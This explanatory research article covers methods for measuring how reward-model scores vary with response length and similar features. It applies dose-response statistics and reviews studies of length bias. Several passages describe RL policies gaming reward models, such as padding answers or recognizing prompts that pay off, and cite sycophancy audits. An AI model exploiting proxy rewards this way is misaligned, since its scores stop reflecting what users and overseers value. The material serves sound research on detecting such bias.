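Comparing 200 with 400 tokens gives a result of zero, the same as for an attribute with no effect, even though true reward rises by a full point and falls again between those lengths. Similarly, the finding that a corrected reward model has no length effect fits both a flat curve and one that peaks between the typical short and long rewrites. The experiment gives no evidence of such a peak, but a binary effect can't rule it out.

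Comparing 200 tokens with 300 avoids that mistake but misses the fall in reward beyond 300. A straight line, a curve that levels off at 300 tokens and the actual parabola all have the same values at 200 and 300 tokens, but at 500 tokens their values are 3, 1 and −3, respectively. This matters most for optimization, which shifts answers toward lengths that the experimenter may not have measured.

With 350 tokens as the higher level, the effect is positive (+0.75), even though true reward peaks at a shorter length and falls by about 0.01 with each added token at 350. A developer who concludes from the positive effect that longer is better would make responses longer even though this lowers true reward. The comparison gives the average slope over 150 tokens, but the next training step depends on the slope at the current length.

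The choice of levels matters even when reward flattens without reversing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that the score of an uncorrected reward model flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. Comparing two lengths above that point would show almost no effect of length, even if the effect is large below it.

Opposite effects on different prompts can also cancel out. Suppose reward rises by 0.01 per token on requests for an explanation and falls by 0.01 per token on questions with a one-word answer. Going from 200 to 400 tokens would add two points on the first kind of prompt and subtract two on the second, so with equal numbers of each, the average effect would be zero. Testing more lengths wouldn't help, because the average curve would be flat everywhere. The effect would appear only in separate curves for each kind of prompt. A policy could still gain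 reward on both kinds by writing longer explanations and shorter factual answers.

Averaging across prompts can also give a misleading best dose. If true reward has the same shape as in the worked example, but peaks at 200 tokens for half the prompts and at 400 for the other half, the average curve peaks at 300. The average reward at 300 tokens is 0, although the reward for each half is 1 at its own best length.

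*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, found that the correlation between response length and sycophancy score changed sign with the type of prompt. The rank correlation was +0.178 across 1,200 responses and +0.548 among prompts that invoked authority to pressure the model. Among prompts from users seeking praise, it was −0.163, because the most flattering replies there were short and effusive. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would expect longer replies to be more sycophantic for every type of prompt. These are observed correlations with judges' sycophancy scores, not effects on reward.

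### Splitting answers at a cutoff

Responses that models have already produced vary continuously in length, so researchers who want two groups have to create them, often by splitting at the median. Statisticians call this dichotomizing. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) describes its drawbacks in medical research, and most of them also apply to reward scores.

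Splitting a predictor into two levels reduces precision. When the predictor has a normal distribution, splitting it at the median is 65% as efficient as analyzing the exact values. Splitting 1,000 answers into long and short therefore gives about as much information as 650 answers with exact lengths. For an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high values, the efficiency is 48%. Answer lengths often have a long tail too, so splitting them could lose more than a third of the information.

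The split also discards the shape of the relationship between length and reward. With a cutoff at 200 tokens, answers of 201 and 400 tokens count as equally long, while answers of 199 and 201 count as different. The fitted curve is a single step, so it can't show whether the effect of length changes in size or direction as answers get longer.

When a study splits answers at the median length, the cutoff depends on the sample. The starting model in the worked example writes answers with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. Splitting them at the median gives the long half an average true reward of 0.55 and the short half −1.05, an advantage of 1.6 for long answers. After optimization has moved the mean to 300 tokens, splitting at the new median gives two halves with the same average reward. At a mean of 400 tokens, the long half averages 1.6 less than the short half. Three studies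 of readers with the same preferences could therefore report that length helps, does nothing or hurts. Cutoffs also vary between studies in medicine. Royston and colleagues describe a review of breast cancer studies that had used 19 different cutoffs for one measure of tumor growth, ranging from 2.6% to 12.5% of cells.

Searching for the cutoff that gives the clearest result is worse, because it raises the rate of false positives from the nominal 5% to between 25% and 50% and exaggerates the difference between the groups. Using data from a liver disease trial, Royston and colleagues randomly split the patients in half 50 times and looked for the best age cutoff in each half. In 41 of the 50 splits, the best cutoff was near 52 years in one half and near 65 in the other.

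Dichotomizing a variable also makes adjusting for it less effective. In the same trial, the drug and placebo groups differed by chance in bilirubin, a blood measure that strongly predicts survival. The drug's estimated hazard ratio, its risk of death relative to the placebo, was 0.83 before adjusting for bilirubin, 0.76 after adjusting with bilirubin split at the median, 0.67 with four groups and 0.61 with bilirubin as a continuous variable. In a study of confident tone that controls for length with a long/short label, some of the effect of length would likewise appear as an effect of confidence. In simulations by Austin and Brunner (2004), false positives from this source could stay frequent even with five categories.

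Researchers still often categorize continuous variables. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, a systematic review, found that 67 of 118 studies had categorized at least one continuous predictor. Of those 67, 40 used two groups and 56 gave no reason for categorizing. *Review of guidance papers on regression modeling in statistical series* found that many authors opposed categorizing, partly because it conceals nonlinearity, while others recommended it for nonlinear relationships. That recommendation makes sense only with more than two categories, because two can't show even a rough curve.

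Some cutoffs are legitimate. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* gives the example of test scores the US armed forces use to decide who may enlist. A fixed word limit in a writing task would be similar, because exceeding it has a consequence of its own.

Keeping the exact values also has risks. Royston and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to the liver data, and it showed the risk of death falling at very high bilirubin, which they considered biologically implausible. A dip in reward at the longest lengths, where there are few answers, could also be spurious, so an apparent reversal needs to be tested.

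### When two levels are enough

One advantage of using two levels is precision. Researchers have compared extreme groups since the 1930s, as Preacher (2015) recounts, to gain statistical power, make lines easier to fit and collect less data. If the response is a straight line, the variance of the estimated slope is σ²/(n × Var(x)), where σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of answers and Var(x) is the variance of their doses. Putting half the answers at each end of the range makes Var(x) as large as possible. For the same precision, adding a middle dose and using all three equally takes 50% more answers than using two levels, and spreading the doses evenly over the range takes three times as many as two levels.

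Comparing extreme groups helps in existing data, too. Gelman and Park show in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third* that comparing the top quarter or third of a predictor with the bottom quarter or third keeps 80% to 90% of the efficiency of a linear regression. This recovers about half of the efficiency that a two-way split loses. But it leaves out the middle of the range, so it can miss a peak there. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) warn that comparing extremes causes little-recognized problems in choosing the right model and interpreting the result.

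Cost is a weaker reason to compare only two levels. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite. Rewriting each review once and then again to each of five target lengths would take six rewrites instead of two and cost about $180 at the same prices. Longer answers would cost more, but still little compared with human judgments.

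The stronger argument for comparing only two levels is that it is easier to show a causal effect. The side effects of rewriting have to cancel in only one contrast, whereas in a five-level study they have to be alike at all five levels. That is harder to believe when one rewrite adds 20 words and another triples the answer's length, since a rewriter can hardly triple the length without adding claims.

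Two levels are also enough to find a direction if the curve is monotonic over the range that matters. If reward either never falls or never rises as length increases from 100 to 600 tokens, a higher score at 400 tokens than at 200 shows that it never falls. The comparison still doesn't show where the curve is steep or flat, and it describes individual prompts only if their curves run in the same direction.

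Sometimes the reward formula is enough to tell whether this condition holds. The length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues built rises up to its target length and falls after it, so comparing any two lengths below the target correctly shows that reward rises on that side. A learned reward model has no such formula, so checking the condition requires testing more than two levels. SAS's *Example 7.3 Factorial Design with Center Points*, from a statistics manual, notes that two-level experiments assume a nearly linear response and recommends adding points in the center to check for curvature. NIST, the US standards agency, describes three-level designs as a way to model that curvature. With levels at 200 and 300 tokens in the worked example, a center point at 250 would have a true reward of 0.75, compared with 0.5 on a straight line. The gap shows that the gains shrink as length increases,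 but it doesn't show that reward will eventually fall.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models from the inside, located directions in a model's internal state that correspond to concepts such as confidence and verbosity, then added six different amounts of each, from −2 to 2. On Skywork, a reward model, the score rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.77 per unit of confidence and 0.91 per unit of verbosity. Within that range, two doses would have been enough to show that both raised the score.

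But a unit of internal verbosity isn't a number of words, and the straight line may also be due in large part to the method. A reward model's last step typically computes the score as a weighted sum of its internal state, so a change that reaches this step intact must produce a straight line. For all five concepts with published figures, the slope is 2.8 to 2.9 times the concept's alignment with those weights, which fits this explanation. The result is therefore weak evidence that the score would keep rising if someone made the text itself more verbose.

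Such a check must also cover the levels found in the optimized policy's answers. Developers can measure these levels after a trial training run and repeat the check if they fall outside the tested range. In the worked example, true reward rises steadily as answers lengthen from 200 to 300 tokens, so a check confined to that range would pass. But with a KL weight of 0.1, the policy's answers average 450 tokens, which is outside the range tested.

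## Designs and tests for estimating a full curve

Drug developers also have to estimate a full curve from a few doses. Bornkamp, Bretz and Pinheiro (2013), in *Request for CHMP Qualification Opinion*, a dossier from the drug company Novartis to European regulators, attribute some failed late-stage trials to poorly chosen doses. They write that past studies often covered only a few doses in a narrow range, mostly near the top of the curve. Trials typically have about five doses, for ethical and logistic reasons. Tests of a reward model involve no patients, so researchers can score one answer at twenty lengths for a few cents. The same statistical methods apply here, and some work better with that many points.

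### Choosing and spacing the doses

The doses should range from less than the starting model writes to more than the optimized policy is likely to write. Equal steps within that range suit a straight line. A saturating curve bends most at low doses, so doubling the dose at each step is usually better, for example 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 tokens.

Doubling the length at each step leaves wide gaps between the longest responses tested, so a peak between 800 and 1,600 tokens could go unnoticed. To detect whether reward starts to fall, a study therefore needs extra lengths at the long end, with at least two on each side of any suspected peak.

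### The Emax model for saturation

Pharmacologists often describe saturation with the Emax model:

R(d) = E0 + Emax × d / (ED50 + d)

E0 is the response at a dose of zero, Emax is the most that the dose can add, and ED50 is the dose that adds half of Emax. As an invented example, suppose the dose is the number of specific facts in an answer, with E0 = 0, Emax = 6 and ED50 = 1. Answers with 0 to 5 facts then score 0, 3, 4, 4.5, 4.8 and 5, so the first fact adds 3 points and the fifth adds 0.2.

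ED50 is especially useful for reward models because it doesn't depend on the unit of reward. Doubling every score doubles Emax but leaves ED50 at one fact, so researchers can compare ED50 between two reward models with unrelated scales. They can also look for the smallest dose that produces a chosen share of the largest effect in the tested range. In the example, two facts produce 80% of the effect of five facts.

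The estimates are reliable only if the doses cover a wide enough range. For example, a curve with an Emax of 10 points and an ED50 of 1,000 tokens has risen by 0.91 points at 100 tokens, while one with an Emax of 20 points and an ED50 of 2,000 tokens has risen by 0.95. A researcher with only noisy scores up to that length couldn't tell the curves apart, although their plateaus are 10 points apart. An Emax curve also never reverses, so a researcher who fits only this model has assumed that there is no reversal.

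### Choosing among shapes with MCP-Mod

MCP-Mod, which Bretz, Pinheiro and Branson introduced in 2005, starts from several candidate shapes. The name stands for multiple comparison procedures and modeling. Bornkamp, Pinheiro and Bretz (2009) describe the steps in *MCPMod*. Before seeing the data, researchers choose the shapes and guess the parameters that determine them, such as ED50. They then test whether the average scores at the different doses follow each shape:

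T = Σ cᵢȲᵢ / (S × √(Σ cᵢ²/nᵢ))

Here Ȳᵢ is the average score at dose i, nᵢ is the number of answers at that dose, and S is the standard deviation of scores within a dose. The weights cᵢ add up to zero. With equal numbers of answers at each dose, each weight is proportional to the candidate curve's height at that dose minus the curve's average height. If the largest T passes a threshold that allows for the number of shapes, researchers fit the significant models and choose one, for example the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter.

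The table applies this to the facts example, with 10 answers per dose, a standard deviation of 2 points and average scores exactly on the true curve.

| Candidate shape | T | AIC above the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Emax, with ED50 at 1 fact | 6.6 | 0 |
| Straight line | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Parabola, with its peak at 3 facts | 5.7 | 1.7 |

All three shapes easily pass the threshold of about 2. A significant result for the parabola shows that the number of facts affects the score, but it isn't evidence of a peak. The AIC difference of 1.7 between the Emax model and the parabola is too small to choose between them. Researchers can average the models instead, but the usual AIC weights would give the parabola about 30%. With 100 answers per dose, the difference grows to about 17, which clearly favors the Emax model.

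Bornkamp and colleagues report that a wrong guess about a shape's parameters often reduces power only slightly, because another candidate shape detects the signal. Leaving hump-shaped curves out of the candidate set is a more serious problem, because the modeling step can't find a hump without one. The standard formulas also assume separate groups at each dose, so an analysis of several versions of the same answer has to account for their shared prompt. For new analyses, CRAN's *MCPMod* page directs users to its successor, DoseFinding.

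### Splines

A spline is a curve made of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Each part depends mainly on nearby data, so scores at 50 tokens have little influence on the curve at 1,500. This makes splines good for showing unexpected shapes. Researchers usually choose how smooth to make the curve by fitting it to part of the data and predicting the rest. For reward models, they should hold out whole prompts, because versions of the same answer resemble each other.

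Bornkamp and colleagues consider flexible curve-fitting methods unreliable for most drug trials because five doses are too few. Reward models can be tested at many more levels of length, confidence or detail. But a flexible curve is still a poor basis for a test, since the amount of smoothing may determine whether the curve dips at the end.

### The debate over reversals in toxicology

Toxicologists have long disagreed about how often dose-response curves reverse. Regulators traditionally test high doses and infer a safe level below them, which works only if harm decreases with the dose. In a 2012 review, Laura Vandenberg and colleagues argued that hormones and chemicals that interfere with them often don't follow this pattern. For example, high doses can poison the cells that would have responded, or cause them to lose hormone receptors. Lorenz Rhomberg and Julie Goodman objected that Vandenberg's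 team hadn't systematically weighed their examples against contrary evidence. In a 2013 draft assessment, the US Environmental Protection Agency accepted that curves can reverse but judged that this was uncommon and that existing tests were unlikely to miss them.

Both arguments apply to reward models. A reversal is plausible wherever a model has learned two preferences that conflict, such as rewarding detail and penalizing repetition. But testing many curves can also produce false reversals. If 50 curves all rise and then level off, and researchers test each for a fall at the 5% level, two or three will appear to reverse by chance.

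### Why a significant quadratic term is not enough

The common test for a reversal is to fit a parabola, R = a + bx + cx², and check whether c is significantly negative. A negative c shows only that the slope decreases, which is also true of a curve that levels off. A least-squares fit to the facts example gives R = 0.34 + 2.38x − 0.30x².

| Facts | True score | Parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
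| 1 | 3 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.91 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.79 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 5.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.76 |

The parabola explains 96% of the variation in the average scores, but it peaks at 4.0 facts and then falls, while the true score keeps rising. With 100 answers per dose and a standard deviation of 2 points, the quadratic term would be about nine standard errors below zero.

The steep rise at the low end of the curve causes the false fall. A parabola can't stay level, so one that rises steeply and then flattens has to turn down. If the researcher drops the answers with no facts and refits the parabola, the peak moves to 4.9 facts and the fall almost disappears, although the scores for four and five facts have not changed.

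Simonsohn (2025, *Bending Over Backwards*) found this pattern in a study of 188 workers, which concluded that moderate AI users were the most creative. About 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the seven-point scale for AI use, and fewer than 10% were near the top. When he dropped the lowest values, the apparent decline in creativity at high use disappeared. Collections of model answers can have the same imbalance, with many short answers and few very long ones.

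### Testing the slope at both ends

In *With or Without U?*, Lind and Mehlum (2010) proposed a stricter test. For a hump, the fitted curve must rise at the low end of the chosen range and fall at the high end. With a parabola, the slopes at these ends are b + 2cx at the lowest and highest x. Researchers run a one-sided test on each slope and conclude that there is a hump only if both tests are significant. (According to one sentence in the 2007 working version, either is enough, but the formula in that version requires both.) At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the peak lies entirely inside the range.

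The test can weaken a result considerably. Lind and Mehlum applied it to 232 observations of income and inequality from 29 countries. The quadratic term had a t-value of 2.89, but the t-value for the downward slope at the highest incomes was only 1.85, just enough for significance at 5%.

However, the test relies on the assumed form of the curve. In the facts example, the parabola's slope is +2.38 at zero facts and −0.62 at five. With 100 answers per dose, the t-values are about 14 and −3.6, and the 90% interval for the peak runs from 3.7 to 4.3 facts. The test therefore confirms a reversal that doesn't exist. Lind and Mehlum also allow forms other than a parabola. If the researcher replaced x² with 1/(1 + x), the model would contain the true curve and the slope at five facts would correctly be +0.17, but the researcher would have to know to choose that form.

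### The two-lines test

Simonsohn's *Two Lines* (2018) presents a test that doesn't assume a functional form for the curve. The test splits the doses at a breakpoint and fits one straight line below it and another above it. It detects a reversal only if the two slopes have opposite signs and both are significant. The lines don't have to match the curve, because each slope only estimates the average rise or fall over its part of the range. In the facts example, the line for zero to two facts rises by 2 points per fact, and the line for three to five rises by 0.25. Both slopes are positive, so the test correctly finds no reversal.

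To choose the breakpoint, the procedure first fits a smooth curve and finds its highest interior point. It then moves the breakpoint to give more data to the line with weaker evidence, which is why it is called the Robin Hood procedure. Simonsohn (2017) explains in *Two-lines* that the two lines must be allowed not to meet, because forcing them to meet can produce many false reversals. Adding a third line for a flat middle section greatly reduces power. Simonsohn switched to standard errors that allow for unequal noise after a reader found a case with about 20% false positives, in which noise differed between the two parts of the range. In the study of AI and creativity, the test gave p = 0.81 for the supposed reversal.

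The test can still miss a real reversal that comes late. If reward rises slowly from 400 to 1,200 tokens and drops a little by 1,600, the upper line may slope upward. Comparing the reward at the apparent peak with the reward at the longest length would catch this drop.

### Curves from answers that already exist

These tests assume that the groups differ only in dose. If researchers use answers as models wrote them, they first have to adjust for everything else that affects both the dose and the score. *Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects* (Kennedy, Ma and colleagues, 2015) defines the target as the average outcome if every unit received dose a. Plotting that average for each value of a gives the manipulated curve.

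Estimating the curve at dose a requires every kind of unit to have some chance of receiving that dose. Kennedy and colleagues call this positivity and note that it can be a particularly strong assumption for continuous doses. Suppose easy questions get answers of 20 to 100 tokens and an average score of 5, while hard ones get answers of 300 to 800 tokens and an average score of 1. The observed curve falls by four points even if length has no effect within either group. Adjusting for difficulty can't correct this, because the data contain no long answers to easy questions and no short answers to hard ones, so any estimate for them is an extrapolation.

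Rewriting every answer to every length solves this problem by design, but another of their conditions is that each dose comes in only one version. Length doesn't meet this condition because there is more than one way to lengthen an answer, so the experimenter has to treat each way as a separate experiment.

Where doses do overlap, researchers can adjust in two established ways. In one, described in *The Propensity Score with Continuous Treatments*, Hirano and Imbens (2004) use a unit's background to estimate how likely it was to receive each dose. They model the outcome from the dose and this likelihood, then average the predictions over all units at each dose. They tested the method on 237 lottery winners, whose prize sizes were related to their backgrounds because winners of large prizes answered the survey less often. In 39 comparisons of background characteristics between prize groups,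 at least 14 differences were significant before adjustment and only 2 after. A researcher could check in the same way whether long and short answers come from similar prompts. However, the lottery analysis modeled earnings with a quadratic function of the prize, and copying that choice would bring back the risk of a false reversal.

Kennedy and colleagues combine a model of the dose with a model of the outcome, then smooth the result without assuming a shape for the curve. Their estimate is "doubly robust", meaning that it approaches the true curve as the amount of data grows if either model is right. In simulations with 10,000 units, the average bias was 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points when at least one model was right and 1.8 points when both were wrong.

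The method was applied to 2,976 hospitals. An earlier study had compared high with low nurse staffing and found that better-staffed hospitals were less likely to pay penalties for readmitted patients. The full curve showed that the estimated chance of a penalty stayed at about 73% up to five nursing hours per patient day, then fell to about 60% at eleven. The two-level comparison found the right direction but couldn't show that extra staff made little difference below five hours.

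*A nonparametric doubly robust test for a continuous treatment effect* (2022) tests whether such a curve is constant. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that the dose matters somewhere, but it doesn't distinguish a steady rise from a reversal.

### One curve for each prompt

Hirano and Imbens distinguish the curve for a single unit from the average curve over all units. In a typical trial, each patient receives one dose, so researchers can't observe that patient's whole curve. A reward model can score every version of an answer, so researchers can observe the curve for each prompt, although variation in the rewriting still affects it. They should look at these curves before averaging them, partly because opposite effects can cancel out in the average.

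The average curve can be smooth even when no single prompt's curve is. Suppose each prompt's score jumps from 0 to 6 once the answer contains enough facts. One fact is enough for 50% of prompts, two for 67%, three for 75%, four for 80% and five for 83%. The average scores for zero to five facts are then 0, 3, 4, 4.5, 4.8 and 5, the same as in the Emax example. But the second fact adds 6 points on one prompt in six and nothing on the others. A policy that learned to recognize those prompts could collect the reward without adding detail to its other answers.

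Individual curves are noisy, so counting their peaks is misleading. With seven doses and no real effect, the highest score would fall at one of the five interior doses for about 71% of prompts by chance alone. If scores for a group of prompts seem to peak at 400 tokens, a real peak should appear again in a fresh set of rewrites.

### What the straight lines in reward-lens show

Adding a dose inside the model, as *reward-lens* did with its concept directions, avoids rewriting. This produced straight lines on Skywork, but how much we can learn from them depends on where in the model the dose was added.

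By default, the library both extracts the direction and adds it after the last layer, and the paper mentions no other layer for this experiment. Only two steps remain from there to the score. The model rescales its internal state to a standard size, and the reward head takes a weighted sum. If h is the internal state, v a concept direction of length one, α the dose and w the head's weights, the score is approximately

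r(α) = w·(h + αv) / s + b

Here s is the length of the state after the addition, and b is a constant. The formula leaves out a fixed weight that the model applies to each coordinate when rescaling. If h has length 100, a dose of 2 changes s by at most 2%. The score is then almost exactly a straight line in α, with a slope of |w|/s times the cosine between v and w. Dividing each slope by its cosine should therefore give nearly the same number for every concept.

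| Concept | Cosine with the reward head | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The ratios differ by less than 5%, as expected from the arithmetic. Adding a random direction at the same point would also give a straight line, so the straight line for agreement isn't evidence about the concept. The paper, however, treats it as a strong sign that the model represents the concept as a linear direction.

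For ArmoRM, the ratio varies more than twofold, from 0.05 to 0.10. This also fits the explanation, because ArmoRM weights its 19 objectives differently for each prompt, while the library measures the cosine with their unweighted average, which isn't the direction that produces the score.

Other results from the same experiment make the directions hard to interpret. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both raise Skywork's score by similar amounts, so the two directions may share something unrelated to either concept. In the library's test on real text, Skywork on average gave lower scores to the longer answer in three pairs and to the more confident answer in two pairs, the reverse of what the slopes suggest. So few pairs can only raise doubt about the slopes, and the paper recommends using at least 30.

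The changes tested were also small. Moving helpfulness from −2 to 2 changes the score by 3.4 points, while the answers in the helpfulness test pairs differ by 6.4 points on average. Adding the direction at an earlier layer would be more informative, because the remaining layers could make the curve nonlinear. That test would need random directions for comparison and a check that the altered states still resemble those that real answers produce. It would still only describe how the model processes a direction, so real answers would have to be scored to show whether reward reverses as text gets longer.

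### A protocol for length

If a trial training run produces answers of up to about 1,200 tokens, suitable lengths to test would be 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600 tokens. The prompts should include 700 of each of several kinds, such as factual questions, requests for explanation and writing tasks. Researchers would use half of each kind to explore the curves and keep the other half for testing.

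Each prompt starts with one answer and a list of claims short enough to fit into 50 tokens. A language model first rewrites the answer without changing its length, so that every later version carries the same side effects of rewriting. Using this rewritten answer and the prompt, the model then writes two versions at each of the seven lengths, one that adds correct examples and explanations and one that adds only words. Each version is made directly from the rewritten answer because lost facts and errors would build up if each were made from the previous one. The design takes 15 rewrites per prompt and 31,500 in all, which would cost about $38 at the price Reber and colleagues paid, although longer texts would cost more.

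Before looking at any reward scores, researchers count the tokens and claims in each version and record its correctness, formatting and stated confidence, with people reviewing a sample. Correctness, formatting and confidence should stay the same as length increases, and so should the number of claims, except in versions with added content. If one version fails, researchers have to drop the whole prompt, because dropping only its 1,600-token version, for example, would leave different prompts at different lengths. A second set of rewrites for some prompts shows how much scores vary when the target length is the same. Researchers should also confirm that the longest answers aren't cut off before the reward model scores them.

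Researchers use the exploratory half of the prompts to plot the curve for each prompt, fit a spline to the average for each kind of prompt, and choose a breakpoint with at least two lengths on each side. In the reserved half, they fit two lines to each prompt's scores against the logarithm of length, one up to the breakpoint and one above it. They then test whether the average lower slope is positive and the average upper slope is negative. Because the breakpoint comes from other prompts, it isn't fitted to chance patterns in the test data.

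With three kinds of prompts and two ways of lengthening answers, there are six tests, so each should use a significance level of 5% divided by six. If the change in score from the breakpoint to the longest answer varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, about 340 prompts give a 90% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.2 points, and the reserved half has 350 prompts of each kind.

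Reward reverses if the slope is significantly positive below the breakpoint and significantly negative above it. Reward saturates if the slope below the breakpoint is positive and the confidence interval for the change in reward beyond it stays within 0.2 points of zero. A wide interval that includes zero is inconclusive, and more prompts are needed to narrow it. Human ratings of the versions on both sides of the breakpoint can then show whether true reward changes direction at the same length.

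## Length and the scores of learned reward models

Length is easier to measure than confidence or detail, because counting tokens takes no judgment. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues sorted model answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and averaged the learned reward in each bin, both before and after reinforcement learning. They used three datasets, WebGPT (long-form answers that people compared), Stack (technical answers with upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogue). Scores rose with length on all three. They also used the bins to estimate how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers.

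### The share of the gain that came with length

Each bin's gain is its average score after training minus its average score before training. The non-length gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers each bin held from both models together. Dividing the non-length gain by the total gain gives the share of the gain that isn't due to length.

In an invented example with only two length bins, 80 short answers average a reward of 1.0 and 20 long ones average 2.0 before training, so the overall average is 1.2. After training, 20 short answers average 1.1 and 80 long ones average 2.1, which raises the overall average to 1.9. The total gain is 0.7, but the gain within each bin is only 0.1, so the share not due to length is 14%. The rest comes from the shift toward long answers, which score higher.

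| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Total gain | Gain within bins | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came with longer answers, and answers of the same length scored almost the same before and after training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that Stack differs because its answers were already close to the length limit before training, which left little room to lengthen them. Technical questions may also make the reward model rely more on features other than length.

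The 2.0% for WebGPT rests on few comparable answers, because lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. Stack had the same problem. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with a KL penalty three times as strong. This reduced the average length after training from 230 tokens to 120 on WebGPT, but made little difference on Stack (250 instead of 257) and RLCD (97 instead of 94). The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

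Here, "due to length" covers the effect of every difference between short and long answers, including any useful content in the long ones, because the calculation uses the observed curve.

The pattern also holds among answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts don't explain it. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and correlated score with length, the average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. These correlations are strong, but they don't show the shape of the relationship. If answer lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 200 tokens, and reward rises steadily up to 100 tokens and then stays level, the correlation is still 0.89.

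The preference labels favor longer answers much less than the scores do. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would learn to score the longer one 0.23, 0.39 or 0.54 points higher, respectively.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the source of the stronger preference by tracking the score gap for each training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the model learned little from most pairs. When it became confident, it usually favored the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. The researchers suggest that reward models may rely too much on a small set of easy pairs in which length predicts the label.

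### Rewarding length alone

The same researchers also replaced the learned reward with the length target described earlier, which depends only on an answer's length and peaks at a chosen number of tokens. They had simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compare the resulting answers with the starting model's answers to 500 new prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won, with average answer length in tokens in brackets.

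| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length target | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length target, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on a target length did about as well as the learned one. This is a poor result for the learned reward models, but it doesn't mean that the annotators simply chose longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer than the answers from the model trained on the length target, but it won less often. Dropping the KL penalty made answers on both datasets longer still, and these answers won less often than those trained with the penalty.

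Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty matters because repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model. A policy that must reach the target length without drifting far from that model may have to write more descriptive answers. If they are right, the benefit of a given length depends on how the policy reaches it. The simulated annotators may also have their own length bias, as the researchers note, so these win rates are an uncertain measure of true reward.

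### A curve fitted to length alone

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a similar pattern on other data. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, used it to score 4,000 model answers and plotted the scores against the logarithm of length. Longer answers tended to score higher, but the team didn't fit a curve to the relationship.

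Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) did so in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, using preference pairs from the same collection. They first trained ordinary reward models on 30,000 pairs, starting from the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They then trained a much smaller network to predict the reward from only the number of tokens in an answer. This network turns the token count into 32 numbers, using a method modeled on how language models encode a word's position in a text. It then passes these numbers through several layers to produce a predicted reward.

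The network learns by minimizing

loss = −|ρ(r, r̂)|

Here r is the reward model's score, r̂ is the score predicted from length, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between them. The correlation measures how close the relationship between r and r̂ is to a straight line, but the relationship between length and r̂ can take any shape.

No function of length correlates better with reward than the average reward at each length, so the network approximates that curve. It recovers only the shape, because shifting or stretching the predictions leaves the correlation unchanged. The loss uses the absolute value of the correlation, so turning the curve upside down doesn't change the loss either, and the direction has to come from comparing the curve with the actual scores.

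Zhao and colleagues found that after 200 training steps, the fitted curve for reward rose with length in nearly a straight line up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, it was much flatter and in some cases declined slightly.

The flattening is better supported than the decline. The paper reports no test of the decline, such as a two-lines test with the breakpoint near 100 tokens, so the dip could be spurious. The size of the bend is also unknown in any meaningful unit because the fitting method discards the scale of the reward.

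The ordinary reward models relied on length enough to affect their accuracy on held-out pairs. The Qwen-based model matched people's preferences 81% of the time when they preferred the longer answer and 57% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. For the Gemma-based model the figures were 81% and 48%, the latter slightly worse than guessing.

### What else could bend the curve

Zhao and colleagues treat the fitted curve as a measure of bias, but longer answers may deserve part of the rise in reward. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides what evaluators reward into qualities such as correctness, which don't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. A ten-token answer often leaves out something the user needs, and a good reward model should give it a lower score. Zhao and colleagues also point out that people tend to prefer thorough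 explanations to brief, vague ones, and that some users ask for long answers.

*Reward Bias Substitution* interprets the flattening as consistent with each additional token carrying less new information as answers grow. The curve's shape fits this interpretation, but the network used to fit the curve took only token counts as input. A reward model with a crude preference for length that fades by 100 tokens would produce the same curve. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary length and information separately.

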